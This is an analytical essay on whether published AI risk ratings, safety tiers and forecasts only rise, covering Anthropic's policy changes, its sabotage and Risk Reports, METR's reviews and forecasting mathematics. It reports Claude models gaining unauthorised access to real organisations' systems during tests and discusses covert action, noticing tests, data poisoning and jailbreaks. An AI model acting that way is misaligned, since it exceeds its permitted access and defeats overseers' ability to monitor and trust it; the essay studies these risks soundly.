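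Anthropic gave a reason for each danger the standard was meant to address. The weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The danger from automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

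The argument about weapons is plausible, but it depends on theft remaining the less likely route. A single employee who stole a model and put it online could also give many people access without safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, since Anthropic made the standard easier just before the company first had to meet it. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. People who followed only the tiers would have correctly seen safety requirements become stricter overall that month, but they would have missed that ASL-3 now covered fewer threats.

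Anthropic had already made two similar changes in October 2024, neither of which affected any model's tier. It removed protection against distillation (training a new model on an existing one's outputs) from its ASL-2 security standard, saying that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, so the longer one may have improved the evidence.

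OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some measures may also depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

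OpenAI's rule would apply after a rival's unprotected model had raised the hazard rate. OpenAI could then weaken its own protections, on the grounds that they now prevented less harm, but its model would keep the same tier. Outsiders could not learn of the change from the tier, so the requirement to announce it is important.

### From a promise to pause to public goals

In February 2026, Anthropic made its largest change to what its thresholds require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced this general commitment with recommendations for the whole industry and a separate list of what Anthropic plans to do by itself. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its safety plans, which it describes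 as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone cannot achieve what all could achieve together. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Its pause could therefore leave the world less safe, even though it reduced the risk from that company's own models.

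Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but it may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which may be when the world's hazard rate is highest.

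*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement against Anthropic cited its decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) describes similar criticism from the Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark.

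There are good replies to the collective-action argument itself. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before rivals had forced it to choose. Conditional promises also work poorly if everyone makes them, because when each company waits for its rivals to show restraint first, all of them can keep their promises without anyone stopping. A company that commits unconditionally takes a greater risk, but it gives others a commitment to match and governments evidence that a pause is possible.

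The weakness of this reply is that a company may not keep a unilateral promise once doing so puts it at a disadvantage. If Anthropic would have rewritten the policy anyway when it had to pause, dropping the promise early at least made its intentions clearer. The new policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution relatively small. Under that rule, Anthropic could report a high level of danger and still go ahead.

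Holden Karnofsky helped develop responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that one original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by declaring that training a sufficiently capable model without them would be unsafe. He thinks this did not require unbreakable commitments, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own standard. Public goals can also create this pressure, but probably less of it, since missing a goal is less embarrassing than breaking a promise. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.

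Anthropic has since held back models without a general promise to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. Its policy had made clear since April that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The decision is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down even after dropping the commitment, but the company also decides when such a pause ends.

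*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares what OpenAI's framework claims with what it permits, and concludes that reducing AI risks effectively would take more than industry self-regulation. Anthropic takes a similar view in its policy, which says third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

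## What happened when Anthropic rated its overall risk in words?

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models "very low" in October 2025 and "low" in August 2026, and it does not appear to have ever lowered the rating. In August it also retroactively raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Together with METR's outside reviews, Anthropic's reports are probably the fullest public record of an AI company revising its risk ratings.

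### From "very low" to "low"

The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025, as practice for reports that its safety framework might later require. It rated the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this rating would also hold for future models within a specified scope, so it was partly a forecast.

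In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same verdict, and it also rated the risk "very low" in its first full Risk Report that month. The wording first changed in April, in the report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned there that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards "if we are to keep risks low". Four months later, it raised the rating one step in its second Risk Report.

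| Published | Document | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | "very low" |
| April 2026 | Report on Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
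| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | "low" |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low" |

Anthropic does not appear to have published a third Risk Report by early December 2026. Under its policy, the next is due by about mid-February 2027.

The ratings don't all describe quite the same thing. The February Risk Report called the danger "sabotage", and the August one called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The August report also covered the internal Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's own capability index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. As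 with Claude Mythos Preview, the higher rating therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards had become worse.

### Why Anthropic raised the rating in August

In its August report, Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. The company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

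Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, about two weeks before it published the Risk Report.

The incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic knew what its models were doing, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it describes the higher rating as reflecting uncertainty and not new evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. None of them was a catastrophe, but they made it less convincing that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, and some of its reassurance depends on that.

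Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating but thought that Anthropic's own argument already ruled out "very low". The last of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as by poisoning a model's training data, is low. If one part of the risk is low, the total can't be very low. This objection assumes that Anthropic uses "low" in the same sense for the part and the whole. In two other claims, Anthropic also calls an expected harm "low", but it then argues that its countermeasures would probably prevent most of that harm, which could bring the remaining risk down to "very low". The report's outline has no such second step for engineered misalignment. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's argument led to "low" even without the extra uncertainty.

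Senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against raising the rating, according to a review of the draft report by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and published its review. The review also criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. A model's review of its own maker's assessment is weak evidence of the report's quality, but the internal dispute suggests that the rating could easily have stayed the same.

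### Could uncertainty have lowered the rating?

Anthropic's reasoning would be lopsided if doubt could only raise a rating, but some lopsidedness follows from how risk is calculated. Mowshowitz summarises the report's definition of risk as total expected harm, which is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

Suppose a company's best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. It then learns something that makes it think the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or ten times higher. The average rises to 5.5 in 1,000, more than five times the original estimate. If the alternative had instead been ten times lower, the average would have fallen to 0.55 in 1,000, a drop of less than half. A rating in words could easily change in the first case and stay the same in the second.

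Uncertainty could therefore lead an even-handed company to raise a rating but hardly ever to lower one. But the company should lower the rating when the uncertainty goes away. If the company in the example later rules out the higher figure, the average drops from 5.5 in 1,000 back to 1 in 1,000.

Some evidence of this kind has arrived since August. In September, Anthropic reported that it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts of model activity for similar incidents. The search found four and no others of similar or worse severity, which should remove some of the doubt. But the company had learned of the fourth incident only in August, because its earlier search had missed a set of transcripts. It also had not yet assessed a separate incident in the UK government's tests of Mythos 5. Given this mixed evidence, Anthropic had good reason to keep the rating at "low" in September.

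The four limitations listed in the August report are a better reason to suspect a bias. Anthropic's models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and they might notice more often than it believes that they are being tested. Some kinds of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Relevant abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow. The first three could each make the true risk higher than the estimate, and the fourth is a worry mainly for the same reason. The list includes no way Anthropic might be too pessimistic, such as by underestimating its own safeguards.

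Such a list is normal for a safety argument, since readers mostly need to know how the argument could fail. But a company that looks only for reasons its estimate might be too low will have little evidence to justify lowering the rating.

The fourth incident also casts doubt on an earlier rating. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose risk Anthropic called "very low but not negligible" the following month. Anthropic does not appear to have revised that rating since, though it did revise an earlier rating for weapons.

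### The correction to the February weapons rating

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its models without their biological-weapons filters on the platforms that contractors used to give feedback. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers its safeguards were meant to stop.

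Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, about nine months after the gap opened, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August the company wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised the February rating to "low".

Anthropic made the correction even though it found no sign of serious misuse. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the gap, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations on topics with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that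 the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

The worse rating is compatible with this conclusion if it describes how exposed the company was during the gap. Anthropic also said that finding one gap made it think it was more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about. Repairing the first gap did not remove that reason for concern.

Anthropic's rating of the risk after the repair is less clear. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that two of four categories, including known weapons, moved up in severity, but neither went above "low". This suggests that the August rating was "low" and that Anthropic didn't lower it after closing the gap. The Next Web reports the corrected February rating but no separate one for the period after the repair. If Anthropic did return the rating to "very low", that would be a rare downward move. But anyone comparing the two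 reports as first published would have missed it, because they would have seen "very low" in both.

The danger from this gap fell in April 2026, when Anthropic closed it. But if the August rating was indeed "low", the published risk rating rose, from "very low" in February, when the filters were off, to "low" in August, when they were on. If the February rating had been accurate, Anthropic might have had an improvement to report in August.

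But other changes could have offset the improvement. The company's models had become much more capable by August. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

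Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might therefore have met the old threshold.

Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it when the model is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to capture. If so, the company's overall judgement matters more than the written threshold, and outsiders learn little from "not crossed" beyond what the company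 already thinks.

### What METR accepted and where it objected

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings but not with its arguments for them. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February rating for automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field was "very low".

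Anthropic based its assessment partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could lead to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, even before fully automating it.

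METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. Anthropic was revising the report during METR's review, but METR's updated review still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

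METR thought Anthropic's rating was correct, but that the report hadn't given readers a good enough reason to believe it. The evidence that confirmed the rating came later, and it could have shown that the rating was wrong.

METR's October review covered the new "low" rating for misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions when Anthropic checked the review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR therefore supported the rating Anthropic chose, but not necessarily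 the "very low" rating that Anthropic thought its arguments could justify.

In November, METR returned to automated research with much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic held that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer registered gains in capability, so they could not settle the matter.

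The automated-research rating probably rose between the February and August reports. METR gives the February rating as "very low" and the August one as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says it stayed at "low", but METR's account of February is more reliable because METR reviewed that section in detail. By METR's account, at least two of Anthropic's four categories rose a step, and known weapons is a third if its August rating was "low".

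Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind the November findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. The disagreement over the threshold therefore does not clearly show that Anthropic made a mistake.

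Still, the known and suspected errors all understate the risk. Anthropic found that its February weapons rating had been too low, and METR suspects that the company missed a crossed threshold in July. Neither appears to have found a rating that was too high. If the early ratings were too low, some of the later rises only corrected them, and risk rose less than the published ratings imply. Some ratings could also have been too high without anyone noticing, because an incident can show that a rating was too low, but a few months without one are compatible with both "low" and "very low".

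## Is a gauge that only rises biased, or has the risk only risen?

The simplest explanation for gauges that only rise is that AI has become more dangerous. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems became far more capable, people used them much more, and some AI systems broke into real organisations' computers.

Capability grew faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best track records at predicting world events). Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI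 researchers was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

AI use also grew quickly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

None of this proves that the overall risk rose, because safeguards also improved. The evidence of actual harm is also thinner than the evidence of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but that total includes crimes committed without AI. The median expert surveyed by the institute gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do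 $100 billion in damage. The break-ins of 2026 were far smaller than that.

Still, anyone who thinks the gauges are biased has to show more than a run of rises.

### The expected-revision rule

The forecast probability of a fixed event, such as an AI catastrophe before 2050, must equal the average of the values it might take next, weighted by their likelihood. This is because a forecaster who expects to raise the number next month already has a reason to raise it today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

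Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and is waiting for the results of a major safety test. There is a 30 percent chance of bad news, which would take the forecast to 20 percent. If good news would take it to x percent, then

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × x = 10,

so x is about 5.7. A forecaster who plans to stay at 10 percent after good news is being inconsistent, because the expected next value would then be 13 percent. Either the forecast should be 13 percent now, or good news should lower it.

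The rule allows rises and falls to differ in number. In this example, a rise is less likely than a fall but more than twice as large. The rule also allows a long run of rises, but it limits how far a forecast is likely to climb. A rational forecaster who starts at 10 percent will reach 20 percent at some point no more than half the time, and 40 percent no more than a quarter of the time. These limits hold for any number of steps, so ten small rises that take a forecast from 10 to 12 percent are weak evidence of bias.

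A forecast that breaks the rule by predictably rising could be either too high or too low, because two different mistakes can produce a record with no falls. Someone who ignores good news will end up with a forecast that is too high. Someone who reacts too little to strong bad news will raise the forecast gradually, and every reading before the last will have been too low. People tend to infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence, according to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021).

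To tell whether a gauge is biased or the risk has only risen, we have to compare forecasts with what happened. Todd's comparison suggests that most people forecasting AI capability were reacting too little, so many of their upward revisions were overdue corrections. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for 2025 that overshot. Nobody can score forecasts of a global AI catastrophe this way, because there hasn't been one.

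### How a coarse scale hides falls

An unbiased forecast can still look one-sided if the publisher rounds it. Suppose a company calls any risk between 5 and 15 percent "low" and any risk between 15 and 30 percent "moderate". In the example above, readers would see a rise from "low" to "moderate" 30 percent of the time. The other 70 percent of the time they would see no change, even though the underlying figure had nearly halved. If ten companies each ran such a test, readers would see three rises on average and no falls.

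A gauge's scale hides falls in risk when bad news is rare and large and good news is frequent and small. AI risk often follows this pattern. A single break-in can change a company's view of its models overnight, while a month without one is only mildly reassuring. If the pattern were reversed, the same scale would hide the rises.

But rounding can't hide falls forever. A second piece of good news of the same strength would take the forecast from 5.7 to about 3.3 percent, below the "low" band. So a coarse scale might explain why a gauge hasn't come down in its first year or two, but it doesn't explain well why a gauge would never come down in a decade of mostly good news.

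Anthropic's rating for misalignment began at "very low", which left little room beneath it, so its first visible change was likely to be upward. We would expect the rise to "low" in August 2026, after a large piece of bad news, both from an unbiased company with a coarse scale and from a company that raises ratings more readily than it lowers them. The company's response to a long run of good news will be more informative.

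### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the expected-revision rule into a statistical test that doesn't require anyone to know what the right forecast was. They compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

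For a forecast probability p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. A rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

The earlier example satisfies this. The forecast starts at 0.10, so its uncertainty is 0.09. Bad news, which has a 30 percent chance, produces movement of 0.01 and raises the uncertainty to 0.16. Good news, which has a 70 percent chance, produces movement of about 0.0018 and lowers the uncertainty to about 0.054. The expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are therefore both about 0.0043.

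To run the test, a researcher collects many forecasts, subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each, and checks whether the average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20 percent more than they should have. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly passed the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

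The test needs far more data than any AI risk gauge provides. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3. A single jump from 10 to 20 percent contributes 0.01, so reaching 3 would take 300 such jumps. If each forecast made the same climb in four equal steps, reaching 3 would take 1,200 forecasts.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting the suspected bias. It mainly detects forecasts that drift back towards 50 percent, and it cannot detect any error in a move that starts at exactly 50 percent. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests would be better at detecting a drift towards one particular outcome. They also show that no test of this kind can reject a single forecast for moving slowly in one direction. Their example is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises his chances, so a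 rational observer could raise the forecast every day until he wins.

Noise in the reported numbers causes false alarms. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of how AI agents update their beliefs, tried this test and a related one on a rational agent. Both tests would have classed the agent as overreacting.

Finally, most of the gauges are not probabilities. Minutes to midnight and safety tiers have no equivalent of p(1 − p), so we can't say how much movement would be too much.

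### Why present danger can drift upward

The expected-revision rule does not apply to a gauge of how dangerous things are now. A thermometer in spring will probably show a higher temperature next month, but that doesn't make today's reading too low. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent this year and everyone expects it to double each year as companies release stronger systems. An accurate gauge would then rise every year, and its makers would know in advance that it would.

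The rule does apply to a forecast for a specific year. If a panel expects next year's hazard rate to be 0.2 percent, its later revisions to that figure should average zero. A reading of 0.15 percent when the year arrives would be good news, even though the gauge had risen from 0.1 percent. Readers could recognise this only if the panel had published its forecast.

So the rule applies to an expert's probability that AI will ever kill everyone, or will do so by some date, but not to a tier that describes what a model can do today. It doesn't clearly apply to the AI Safety Clock either, since IMD presents the clock as a signal of trends, so it isn't irrational in itself that the clock has only moved forward. The rule applies partly to Anthropic's first sabotage rating, because the company expected the rating to hold for some future models too.

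### When leaving a number alone raises it

Because a forecast with a fixed deadline should usually fall as the deadline nears, a number that stays the same can conceal an upward revision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within four years and thinks each year is equally dangerous. The yearly hazard rate h must satisfy

1 − (1 − h)⁴ = 0.10,

which gives about 2.6 percent a year. If the first year passes without a catastrophe, three years remain, and the forecast for the same deadline should be

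1 − (1 − 0.026)³ ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percent.

If the forecaster leaves the figure at 10 percent, readers would see no change, but the implied hazard rate for the remaining years rises by a third, to about 3.5 percent.

This fall is consistent with the expected-revision rule. There is a 2.6 percent chance that the catastrophe happens in the first year, which would take the forecast to 100 percent, and a 97.4 percent chance that the forecast drops to 7.6 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 10 percent. But people read the next forecast only if the catastrophe hasn't happened, so the published revisions should be downward on average.

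How far the figure should fall depends on when the forecaster expected the danger. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives the general formula for updating a forecast of an event that may never come. After each quiet period, the forecaster divides the probability of every later date by one minus the probability they had given to the period that just ended. If only one of the forecaster's ten percentage points belonged to the first year, the new figure would be 9/99, or about 9.1 percent. Someone who had placed all the danger in the final year should not lower the forecast at all. A forecaster can therefore justify keeping the number nearly constant if they believed from the start that AI would become much more dangerous towards the end of the period.

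Long deadlines also make the effect hard to see. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Assuming rapid progress in AI, the median expert gave 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If the risk is the same each year until 2030 and the experts learn nothing else, a year without such a catastrophe should lower the 2030 figure to about 0.8 percent, but the 2100 figure only to about 9.8 percent. Experts who answer in round numbers would probably still give 10 percent for 2100.

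### Forecasts that have moved both ways

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level have moved both earlier and later. They measure timing, not danger, but an earlier date leaves less time to prepare, so this section treats earlier dates as upward moves and later dates as downward ones.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of AI rapidly automating AI research. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have kept a public record of their median dates for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table draws on the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its later updates.

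| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting value |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Down for Kokotajlo, little change for Lifland |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Up |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Up |

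Lifland's move in July 2025 followed corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November 2025, Kokotajlo thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026.

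The forecasts reversed direction in the spring. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new measurements by METR of the length of coding task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimate of the time this length takes to double from five and a half months to about four. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried two further methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and got similar dates. From that update on, the group assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of the forecasters already assumed this, so the new assumption probably explains little of the change.

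The largest recent move came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed most of this to AI itself, which they calculated was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model. They now expected an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

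Kokotajlo's forecasts show that a short run of moves in one direction proves little. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, he moved his median earlier four times, from about 2070 to 2027. The AI Safety Clock's entire record is also a run of four moves. But between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo changed his median four more times, and each change made it later.

We can't apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to these dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that unless we know how uncertain a forecaster was, any sequence of expected values for a quantity such as a date could be rational. A median date should also drift later as time passes without AGI arriving. If someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving this year and it doesn't, the new median is the date by which the old forecast had reached 55 percent. This may account for some of the movement in 2025, but Kokotajlo's median moved by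 about two and a half years in nine months, which is more than the passing of time is likely to explain.

Kokotajlo also forecast on Metaculus, a public platform where people can update their predictions at any time. In 2018 he gave a 30 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and by early 2020 he had raised it to 40 percent. The expected-revision rule does apply to that forecast, and a rational forecaster who starts at 30 percent could rise to 40 percent up to three times in four.

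### Panels and surveys

In large panels, some forecasts fall while others rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the same people in April and May 2026. Participants forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. But of the 264 participants, 11 percent (about 29 people) lowered their forecast by more than one level, while 15 percent (about 40) raised it by that much. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five.

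This panel measured impact, and most of its experts expect AI's effect on the United States to be positive, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more danger. But many informed people found reasons to lower a forecast during months when the published clocks and ratings only rose.

Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers have moved less evenly. AI Impacts has run its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It reports that the forecast date for human-level AI shifted by only about a year between the first two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Part of that change could reflect a different mix of respondents, since the 2023 survey invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. The forecast dates for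 most individual tasks also moved earlier. A summary from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, lists truck driving as the only task whose expected date moved noticeably later.

### Why these forecasts can come down

Forecasters can change a date or a percentage by a small amount, so modest good news shows up in the published figure. Events can also show that a forecast was too early or too late. Someone who predicts AGI for 2027 will be visibly wrong in 2028 if it hasn't arrived, but no event in 2028 could prove that a risk clock should have stood at 22 minutes rather than 18. Revising a forecast also doesn't require changing anything else, so Kokotajlo could move his median a year later without removing a safeguard from any product.

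The AI Futures Project also prepared its readers for revisions in both directions. It planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and it subtitled the April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It had told a reader that its uncertainty about the date should shrink with another year of data, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily grow if progress was slow.

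The Guardian reported the later dates under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group complained that several newspapers had made the change look larger than it was by comparing 2027, the year it once thought most likely, with its new median. Its median was already later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

For most of 2025, the forecasts and the clocks moved in opposite directions. In September, IMD moved its clock from 24 to 20 minutes to midnight, citing GPT-5, just after Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later. Both changes could have been right. AI was improving, which could justify raising a gauge of present danger, but progress was slower than the two forecasters had expected. In 2026 the forecasts and the clocks moved in the same direction, as forecasters who had spent the previous year moving their dates later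 moved them earlier, and panels raised their estimates of AI's impact. That is better evidence of a real rise in risk than another forward move by a clock that has never gone back, because these forecasters had recently shown that they would report the opposite.

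## Why is a fall in AI risk harder to show than a rise?

Even people willing to report good news need evidence for it, and evidence that AI is becoming safer usually builds up more slowly than evidence of danger. No number of months without a serious incident can prove that such incidents never happen, because a single one would disprove it.

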